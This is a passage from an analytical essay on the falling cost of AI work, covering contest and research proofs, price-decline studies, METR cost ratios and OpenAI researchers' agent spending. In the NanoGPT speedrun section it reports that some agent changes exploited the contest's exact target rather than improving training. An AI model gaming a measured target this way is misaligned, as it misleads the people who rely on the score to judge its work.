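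That comparison is probably too favorable. Cline ran every model several times, kept the best score on each problem and left the other runs out of the price, so the scores partly reflect the number of attempts. Language models also did the grading. NVIDIA's own automatic graders gave its entry about 32 points, two more than the official graders, because they credited flawed proofs on the two hardest problems. DeepSeek got full marks on only three problems and earned its other nine points in partial credit. If its score is two points too high, it falls below the gold cutoff.

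The perfect score is more reliable, because a program can check proofs written in Lean. *Eureka* (Ganguly, Singh and colleagues, 2026) lists three systems that have proved all six of the 2026 problems in Lean, including one built on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Their own system, a public proving service, gives a more careful figure for the price of using cheap models. With DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, it proved five of the six problems from 2025 for an average of $1.12 a problem, and five of the six from 2026 for $2.56, including the price of every failed attempt. AlphaProof had needed days of computation for each of three solutions. A little over two years later, a small open model could solve five problems for a few dollars each.

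The same paper shows how fast prices fell on PutnamBench, a fixed set of 672 problems from an American university contest. Seed-Prover 1.5, from 2025, proved 86.5% of them at $300 each, by a third party's estimate. In November 2026, Ganguly and colleagues proved 99.7% at 17 cents each. The price fell about 1,800-fold in roughly a year, close to the ARC rate, while the score improved. The 17 cents is based on DeepSeek's off-peak prices, which are very low for text the model has already processed. At ten times the price for such text, each problem would have cost 45 cents. The older Putnam problems have also been public for decades, so the models were probably trained on ordinary-language solutions to many of them.

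The cheap system still searches. It proved only five of 24 olympiad problems in its first recorded run, and reached 22 after restarting from saved work. But it searches less than earlier systems did. Across all its tests, it used an average of about 100,000 reasoning tokens for each success, roughly as many as o3-preview used in two of the 1,024 samples it drew for a single ARC puzzle.

### The research proofs of autumn 2026

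Contest problems have known solutions, and good students can find them in a few hours. Since October 2026, AI systems have also proved results that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. It is unclear whether these too will soon be within reach of cheap models, and much of the information needed to tell is missing.

On 6 October, OpenAI released 372 results at once. Aaronson (2026) wrote the next day that some came with proofs checked in Lean, but that people understood almost none of them yet. The release included a faster algorithm for the Fourier transform, a calculation that splits a signal into its frequencies. The standard method takes about n log n steps for n numbers, and the new one takes very slightly fewer. On 24 November, OpenAI proved that the fewest possible steps in the standard model of such calculations is about n times the square root of log n. *The FFT Is Not Optimal,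 OpenAI Claims...* (Andreas Maier, December 2026) describes that result and its Lean proof.

The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture was proved in early November. It concerns polynomials, and it implies that a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions about most random inputs with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer needs. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) states that the company's research system found the proof using many copies of a non-public Anthropic model. *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (The Quantum Insider, November 2026) adds that the system found it on the third day of a run.

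Three days is similar to AlphaProof's time in 2024, but duration is a poor measure of compute without the number of copies running. Neither that number nor the compute behind OpenAI's Fourier transform results seems to be public. There is no sign so far that a model using less compute has reproduced any of this work, but most of it is only a few weeks old, and matching any of the contest results with little compute took longer than that.

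The closest thing to a reproduction came from Anthropic, a rival with similar resources. On 23 November, it released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem, and OpenAI released its own proof later the same day. According to Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the two proofs establish different bounds, and Anthropic's is stronger. The ability is therefore not peculiar to one company, but the two releases don't show how much the proofs cost to produce.

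Ganguly and colleagues mention a study of somewhat easier research problems, in which an agent called AlphaProof Nexus used an elaborate search to settle nine open questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The search wasn't essential, because a much simpler program, which just had a model write proofs and revise them in response to Lean, solved the same nine. The simpler program cost more on the hardest questions.

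Later reproductions of a proof will be hard to interpret because, once it is public, the next models train on it. A low-compute model that writes it out may be reproducing its training data rather than finding the proof independently. A fair test would use a low-compute model with no internet access and training data that ends before the proof appeared. Alternatively, researchers could choose a fixed list of open problems and count how many each new generation of low-compute models solves.

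It isn't even clear that these results cost much more than human work would have, because nobody knows what it would have cost for people to prove a conjecture that had been open since 2008. If the proof would have taken several mathematicians ten more years, a run costing a million dollars was cheaper. The research question is then how soon the same money will buy hundreds of such proofs.

### Fields where checking is easy

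Contest graders and Lean are among the cheapest and most reliable verifiers. They made mass sampling worthwhile for the early systems and supplied the rewards for training the later ones. A price record from these fields therefore shows how quickly costs fall when developers have a cheap, reliable verifier.

Even within mathematics, results get worse when fewer formal tools are available. On a set of graduate-level problems about random processes, Ganguly and colleagues' system proved 97% of the statements that used definitions already available to it. It proved only 72% of the statements that had to assume the properties of objects Lean's main library does not yet define. The NVIDIA entry, which worked in ordinary language, had no independent check, and its graders shared the same mistakes.

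When results are easy to check, a developer can also keep spending on an inefficient method. In an example from Redwood Research, a system needs eight times the computation to do tasks twice as long, so its cost relative to human work quadruples each time task length doubles.

### Which cases people remember

The histories of AlphaCode, o1-ioi and AlphaProof are well known partly because of what came afterwards. Writers retell a compute-heavy success as the first step in a trend if later systems soon match it with far less compute, but researchers write few follow-up papers about one that still needs as much, and people stop discussing it. Suppose there have been 20 compute-heavy successes and half were matched with far less compute within two years. If writers follow up eight of those ten but only two of the others, 80% of the successes they cover will have been matched this way, compared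 with 50% of all 20.

Problem 3 of the 2026 mathematics olympiad may be a counterexample. The NVIDIA entry got one point for it and made no progress after hours of further search, and Ganguly and colleagues' cheap model never proved it. But GPT-5.6 Sol, a stronger model, solved it in a run that cost a few dollars for the whole contest. The cheap model also failed to prove Problem 6 from 2025. However, none of the systems in Ganguly and colleagues' comparison proved all six problems from that year, so expensive systems may not have solved it either.

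Catching up took longer in AIMO, a contest for open models. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) reports that in March 2025 commercial models solved all 50 of the contest's problems when given enough computation, while the best open entry, running under the contest's limits, solved 34. A year later, the top entry in the next round solved about 46 of 50. That round used new problems, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but after a year the open entries still hadn't matched the commercial models' perfect score.

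None of these is a clear example of a contest success that stayed expensive for years. That is some evidence for the hopeful reading, but it is weaker than it looks, because most of the expensive successes are less than three years old, several have no published cost, and a search of famous results is likely to miss the forgotten ones. A better record would start with a list of expensive results, made before anyone knew whether they would become cheaper, and follow every one. The proofs of autumn 2026 could serve as that list if their developers published what they spent.

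## Price trends and the cost of AI work against human wages

Famous results are a biased sample, so a forecast also needs prices for models that nobody chose for their history. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) compiled the largest set of such prices they knew of. They used Epoch AI's records of how many tokens models used on three tests. They took the lowest price per token on various dates between April 2024 and November 2025 from archived copies of Artificial Analysis, a site that compares AI models. They then multiplied tokens by price to get the cost of running a model through a whole test once.

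The tests were GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions), OTIS Mock AIME (competition mathematics) and SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software). The data are much better for science than for software, with 138 prices for 93 models on GPQA Diamond but only 21 prices for 19 models on SWE-bench Verified.

### How fast a given score gets cheaper

A new model usually differs from an old one in both price and score. To separate the two, Gundlach and colleagues fitted this equation to each test:

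ln(price) = β₀ + β₁ ln(Y / (1 − Y)) + β₂ t

Here Y is the score as a fraction and t is time in years. The coefficient β₂ is the yearly change in ln(price) at a fixed score, so the price is divided by e^(−β₂) each year. The equation uses the log-odds of the score because the score can't exceed 100% and, in the middle of its range, tends to rise linearly with the logarithm of compute.

The main estimates exclude any model that an earlier model had beaten on both price and score. A buyer who cared only about price and score would never choose such a model, so the remaining prices are close to the price of achieving a fixed score.

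| Test | Yearly fall in price, best-value models | 90% interval | Yearly fall, all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 | 3.8-fold |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 | 7.0-fold |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32 | 1.6-fold |

Gundlach and colleagues summarize this as prices falling by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. The software result is very weak, because its interval includes values below 1, which would mean a rising price. The software test is also the closest of the three to paid work.

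Part of the fall came from sellers accepting smaller profits, which can't go on forever. To estimate the rest, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models, which any company can download and sell access to, so competition keeps the price near the cost of the chips. These prices fell 4.6-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 4.7-fold on the mathematics test. Chips of a given performance got about 30% cheaper each year. Removing that effect leaves a fall of a little over 3-fold a year, which Gundlach and colleagues credit to better algorithms, a term they use broadly to include better training data and distillation.

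Ord assumed nearly the same gain from algorithms in his forecast for o3, so his estimate that prices would fall fourfold a year was reasonable for models in general. The price of solving the ARC puzzles fell much faster, about 1,000-fold a year, partly because o3-preview had drawn 1,024 samples per puzzle and later models could do without nearly all of them. Gundlach and colleagues priced a single run of each test, so their data can't show savings from drawing fewer samples.

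The rate also depended heavily on the score. For models in the highest band of GPQA Diamond scores, the price fell 31-fold a year, while in the lowest band it fell only 1.7-fold. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that developers of stronger models may rely more on distillation, or on designs that run only part of the network for each token. Timing may also contribute, because the price record for a high score starts with the first model to reach it, which is often expensive, whereas low scores were already cheap when the data began. If prices usually drop quickly after a score is first reached and more slowly later, the highest band would show a faster fall.

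### Why other estimates are higher or lower

Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI had earlier found that prices fell between 10-fold and 1,000-fold a year, depending on the task. Their figures differ from those of Gundlach and colleagues largely because they tracked the price per token of models above a given score, while Gundlach and colleagues tracked the price of the whole test. If a new reasoning model costs a tenth as much per token but uses ten times as many tokens, the price per token falls tenfold but the price of the test stays the same.

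Cottier and colleagues also started in April 2023, a year earlier, when prices may have been falling unusually fast, and they had roughly a tenth as many models per test. Epoch AI has since written that the earlier estimate isn't ideal evidence, because it doesn't account for reasoning models and is probably unusually vulnerable to models being trained on the tests. In February 2026, Epoch AI estimated that prices were falling by a factor of "very roughly" 5 to 10 a year. Its FrontierMath example, a threefold fall in eight months, equals about a fivefold fall a year.

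Erol and colleagues measured the expected price of one correct answer, including the cost of failed attempts. Gundlach and colleagues report that this price fell 24.5-fold a year on a set of 500 MATH questions and 3.2-fold a year on the 2024 AIME. The rates differ by a factor of almost eight, even though both are mathematics tests and the method was the same. A forecaster who applies the rate from one test to another could easily be wrong by that much.

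### A cheaper score and a dearer record

The price of the best available score rose while the price of a fixed score fell. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the record-holding model through a test grew 3- to 18-fold a year. These figures are rough because they are based on only five to seven record-holders per test.

Both trends can hold because they track different models. Suppose the best model scores 60% on a test and costs $10 to run. A year later, a small new model gets the same 60% for $2, and a large one that reasons for longer gets 75% for $50. The price of scoring 60% has fallen fivefold, while the price of the top score has risen fivefold. Developers can reach any given score for less than before, but they are spending more to reach higher ones.

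Record scores are a poor guide to what cheap models can do. On GPQA Diamond, the best-value models' log-odds of a correct answer rose by 1.30 a year, but only by 0.68 a year after Gundlach and colleagues adjusted for the price of running the models. A score of 50% would rise to 79% in a year at the first rate and to 66% at the second. So about half of the measured progress came with higher spending.

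Spending mattered much less on the other two tests. The adjustment lowered the yearly gain from 2.6 to 2.2 on the mathematics test and from 1.1 to 0.89 on the software test. Gundlach and colleagues think reinforcement learning may explain this, since developers have applied it most to mathematics and programming and pay for it during training. On the mathematics test, a model that cost ten cents to run matched the score a one-dollar model had reached about three months earlier.

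### How long a cost gap lasts

These rates can be used in the earlier formula for the waiting time, ln(G) / ln(r), where G is the cost gap and r is the factor by which the price falls each year.

| Yearly fall in price | Where the rate comes from | Gap of 10 | Gap of 100 | Gap of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7-fold | lowest GPQA Diamond band | 4.3 years | 8.7 years | 13 years |
| 4-fold | Ord's forecast for o3 | 1.7 years | 3.3 years | 5.0 years |
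| 5-fold | low end of the usual range | 1.4 years | 2.9 years | 4.3 years |
| 10-fold | high end of the usual range | 1.0 year | 2.0 years | 3.0 years |
| 31-fold | highest GPQA Diamond band | 0.7 years | 1.3 years | 2.0 years |

At plausible rates of price decline, a 1,000-fold gap would take between two and five years to close. The 13-year figure probably doesn't apply to an expensive first success, which is by definition at the limit of what models can do. But the 31-fold annual decline may not last two years. If the price fell 31-fold in the first year and fivefold each year after that, closing the gap would take about 3.2 years.

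The statistical uncertainty is as large as the differences between these rows. Across the 90% interval for GPQA Diamond, the time needed to close a thousandfold gap ranges from under three years to nearly eight. For SWE-bench Verified, the gap closes in two years at one end of the interval and never closes at the other.

Epoch AI gives an example closer to ordinary work, in which the first AI able to copy the web interface of a complex economic model does the job for $50,000. If the price falls tenfold each year, it reaches $500 after two years. If it falls fivefold each year, it reaches $2,000, which might still be well below what a programmer would charge. Disagreement about the rate matters much less when the first price is within 10 or 100 times the human price.

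### What an hour of AI work costs

Fixed-score prices show how quickly an old task gets cheaper, but not how the first price of a new, longer task compares with a human wage. METR's time horizons have grown exponentially for years, but if the price of reaching them has grown even faster, AI agents have been getting less competitive with people. Ord raised this possibility in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* in December 2025. He compared such a trend to Formula 1 racing, which shows what is possible at a price few would pay.

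Ord defined an agent's hourly cost as the price of a task at its 50% time horizon, divided by the length of that horizon in human working time. Ord couldn't take the price from METR's total spending, because METR spent just enough on some models to reach the point where they stop improving, and many times more than enough on others. Ord instead used METR's chart of how several models' time horizons grew with the amount spent on each task. With logarithmic axes, any constant hourly cost is a straight line with a slope of one. Ord moved such a line across the chart until it just touched a model's curve, which gave the model's lowest hourly cost.

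The models' lowest hourly costs ranged from $0.40 for Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 to $40 for o3, all well below the $120 an hour that METR assumed for a software engineer. Hourly costs rose steeply as the models approached their limits, from $0.40 to $13 for Grok 4. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, so its cost per task rose from about $10 to $240. At its full time horizon of an hour and a half, o3 cost $350 an hour, or $525 a task. A person would have charged $180 for the same task and would presumably have failed less than half the time.

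The models with longer time horizons also had higher hourly costs. Ord called this moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially, and concluded that practical use of agents would fall further and further behind METR's trend.

Ord had doubts about the data, though. The OpenAI models looked unusually expensive compared with the others, and METR had estimated their prices from those of the especially expensive o1. Ord suspected that the true prices were several times lower, and a similar chart that counted tokens instead of dollars showed a smaller difference between companies. Epoch AI adds that every model in the comparison was among the best when it came out, so the chart couldn't show how quickly the same work gets cheaper afterwards.

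### The reply from individual runs

In 2026, a critic of Ord's analysis used METR's records of individual runs to estimate the price of each run from its token count and a public price list. The critic then divided that price by the cost of having a person do the same task. A cost ratio of 1 means the AI and the person cost the same. For each model, the critic used completed tasks that were between 0.79 and 1.29 times as long as the model's time horizon.

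The median cost ratio for current models was about 3%, and it had not risen from one leading model to the next. At a human wage of $120 an hour, a 3% ratio means that a model costs $3.60 to do a task that takes a person an hour. Among the tasks that a model completed, longer ones didn't have higher ratios than shorter ones, so a few very expensive successes on long tasks can't explain the growth in time horizons.

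The critic then asked how fast time horizons would have grown if companies had refused to spend more than a set fraction of the human cost. For each model, this calculation uses the chance of completing a task of a given length, which falls as tasks get longer, and the chance that a completed task stays within budget, which rises with length. Multiplying the two gives the chance of completing the task within budget. The affordable time horizon is the longest task length for which that chance is at least 50%.

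With no cost limit, the time horizon doubled about every three months. Limits of a quarter, an eighth and a thirty-second of the human cost made hardly any difference, and doubling times stayed between 3.0 and 3.3 months. The tightest limit allows $3.75 for an hour of human work that costs $120. It ruled out some models, but enough recent ones met it to maintain the pace. Doubling times for the 80% time horizon were about the same.

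The critic attributed the disagreement to how Ord read the chart. METR gives every task the same maximum budget and counts unfinished runs as failures. It then fits a curve to the results at all task lengths to find the horizon, the length at which the success rate is 50%. Successes on tasks much longer than the horizon therefore raise it. For GPT-5, spending above $10 a task mostly added successes on tasks of four to 16 hours. Ord's method in effect divides the price of a four-hour task by a horizon of 1.6 hours. Among tasks that take people one to two hours, GPT-5's median cost on those it completed was only $1.29.

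The critic compared that kind of calculation with the median hourly cost of successful runs and found that it overstated costs by a factor of 9 to 64. The spread matters as much as the size, because an error that varies sevenfold between models could create or hide an upward trend.

The critic's objection is convincing, because an employer with a two-hour task has no reason to pay for a four-hour one. The newer price estimates also weaken Ord's most striking claim. The critic applied a version of Ord's method to them and got between $5 and $59 an hour, so even by that method no model cost as much as the engineer.

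### Larger tasks or more spending per task

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, whose ideas inspired the reply, explains that a model's bill can grow because its tasks are larger or because it uses more compute for each unit of work. Only the second brings its cost closer to that of paying a person to do the same work.

Suppose that last year's model did a one-hour task for $4, when a person charged $120. If this year's model does a ten-hour task for $40, the AI's cost has grown tenfold, but so has the person's. Developers could repeat that step many times without making AI work uncompetitive. If the new model needs $400 for the ten-hour task, its cost has risen from about 3% of the person's to 33%, and one more step like that would make it much more expensive than the person. Greenblatt uses the term "inference scaling" only for the second case.

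Greenblatt expects an AI's cost to rise roughly in proportion to the length of a task, as a person's does, until the task gets close to the limit of the AI's ability. Beyond that point, each further gain takes disproportionately more compute. A better model extends the proportional part of the curve to longer tasks. Greenblatt drew his graphs from made-up data and only suspected that most progress in 2025 took this form. The reply provides measurements, at least for METR's tasks.

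The rising cost of record scores on GPQA Diamond counts as inference scaling under Greenblatt's definition, because the questions and the price of having people answer them stay the same. Progress that comes from this higher spending can't continue indefinitely, but it started from a very low price. Among models that were the best value at some point, the median cost of running the entire test was eight cents.

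A cost ratio of 3% also leaves room to deliberately spend more on AI. AISI found that raising the token limit 20-fold lengthened the best models' time horizons on hacking tasks about sevenfold. If actual spending also rose 20-fold and METR's tasks showed the same gain, the cost ratio would roughly triple, to about 9%.

### What the successful runs leave out

The 3% figure counts only successful runs, and among tasks of a given length, models probably succeed more often on those that need little work. The critic acknowledged this and put more weight on the trend than on the level. When the critic included failed runs, the ratios hardly changed for most models but rose for o1-preview, o1 and o3, because their failed runs were also expensive. At the 80% time horizon, where models complete most tasks and this bias matters less, the ratios stayed well below 1.

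Someone who uses an agent also has to pay for its failures. At a 50% success rate, there is one failed run for every success. If a failed run costs as much as a successful one, the AI costs 6% as much as a person for each success. If failed runs cost ten times as much as successful ones, it costs 33% as much. Failures would have to be very expensive for the AI itself to cost more than a person.

Checking and redoing the work could easily cost more than the AI does. Suppose an employer lets an agent try a task once, pays a person to check the result in a tenth of the time the task would take, and has a person do the task when the agent fails, which happens half the time. As shares of the human price, the agent costs 3%, the checking 10% and the redoing 50%, for a total of 63%. Making the agent free would save only three more percentage points, while raising its success rate to 90% would save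 40. If these proportions are at all realistic, reliability is a much larger obstacle than price for agents working near their 50% time horizon. The waiting-time formula is then irrelevant, since the cost gap is below 1 when the first successes appear.

METR's tasks also have clear criteria for success, and developers may have trained on similar tasks. Both would make the models look like better value than they are on messier work. The ratio's level is uncertain too, partly because the public price list showed one model at twice what its developer charged. The data are also getting old. Ord's chart stops at GPT-5, from August 2025, and much of the evidence in the reply concerns tasks that take people a few hours, while the strongest models now often complete tasks that take people a day or more.

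### A problem with no finish line

Much valuable work is never complete. In July 2026, METR (2026) compared people and agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set accuracy as quickly as possible. Since May 2024, contributors had cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR used interviews with two contributors and estimates by a language model to estimate that each further 1% improvement took about 16 hours of human work, or $2,500 at $150 an hour.

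METR then let six models work on the problem, spending up to $10,000 on a single run over five days. It measured each model's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a person would make the same progress. The agent is better value than the person only below that budget. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, so their horizons were zero. GPT-5.5's horizon was $2,300 and Claude Opus 4.8's was $3,300.

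| Assumed human cost of a 1% improvement | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $160 | $120 |
| $2,500 | $2,300 | $3,300 |
| $10,000 | $9,400 | $14,400 |

The exact horizons depend heavily on METR's uncertain estimate of what people cost, so the shape of the agents' curves is more informative. Opus 4.8 found gains of about 1.5% in total and GPT-5.5 about 1%, mostly by adjusting settings, and further gains became increasingly hard to find. At METR's main estimate, people would have achieved the same for $3,750 and $2,500. A run that spent the full $10,000 would therefore have cost 2.7 times as much as people for Opus 4.8 and four times as much for GPT-5.5. Repeating the run wouldn't double the gain, because the agents seem able to find only certain kinds of improvement.

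The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes worth about 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and 50% of GPT-5.5's. Some of the other changes exploited the contest's exact target, for instance by freezing part of the network just before it reached that target.

Falling token prices would not help much here, because experiments on rented chips made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. METR attributes this to its own setup, which gave the agents constant access to 32 chips and probably encouraged waste. It doubts that a more economical setup would let agents find larger improvements. This work looks quite different from METR's time-horizon tasks. An agent can make the first few gains far more cheaply than a person but be unable to make later ones at any sensible price until a better model arrives.

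### What OpenAI's researchers use

The newest figures cover OpenAI's own researchers. The median researcher's daily use of coding agents, valued in dollars, rose from close to zero in February 2026 to about $600 in late August, according to a chart Willison describes. Fortune (2026) also gives more than $600 a day for mid-August. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports $2,400 by October. That is two doublings in about two months, which fits Emberson's estimate in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. Some researchers used up to $23,000 a day, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

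METR's wage of $150 an hour corresponds to a salary of $300,000, or $1,200 for an eight-hour day. The median researcher's agents therefore cost about twice as much as a researcher on that salary. Spending per researcher depends on how much work the agents do as well as on its price, so AI work doesn't necessarily cost twice as much as the same work done by a human. The figures also use OpenAI's customer prices, and OpenAI presumably pays less to run its own models.

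Tasks have grown. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, studied the use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It found a nearly tenfold rise during the first half of 2026 in the share of individual users who submitted at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours. More than 10% of users ran three or more agents at once at some point each week. In June, the median OpenAI researcher's agents and chatbots wrote over 50 times as many tokens as in November 2025. Much of the rise in spending thus comes from more and larger tasks, as Greenblatt's account would suggest.

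But the 3% ratio can't describe all of this spending. At that ratio, a day of work by someone paid $1,200 a day would cost $36, so $2,400 would buy 67 days of finished work per researcher per day. Nothing suggests a gain that large. *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (The Rundown AI, 2026) reports that METR measured progress on well-defined tasks at Anthropic at 1.9 times its earlier rate. Research also needs chips and good ideas, so 67 times the labour wouldn't bring 67 times the progress, but the gap is so large that a good deal of the money must go on failed runs or on work that nobody would have paid a person to do.

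Failures are common. In October, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight, up from 23% and 13% in March. Part of the improvement may come from researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate. Those interviewed complained of "AI slop" and poor research judgement.

In a survey of 101 people at OpenAI, the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents, which gives a rough idea of what the agents are worth to their users. If a team of ten lost four people for those three months, and the other six each used October's median amount of AI, the team would use $14,400 of AI a day at the prices customers pay. At those prices, the exchange would save money only if each of the four people cost more than $3,600 a day, or about $900,000 a year.
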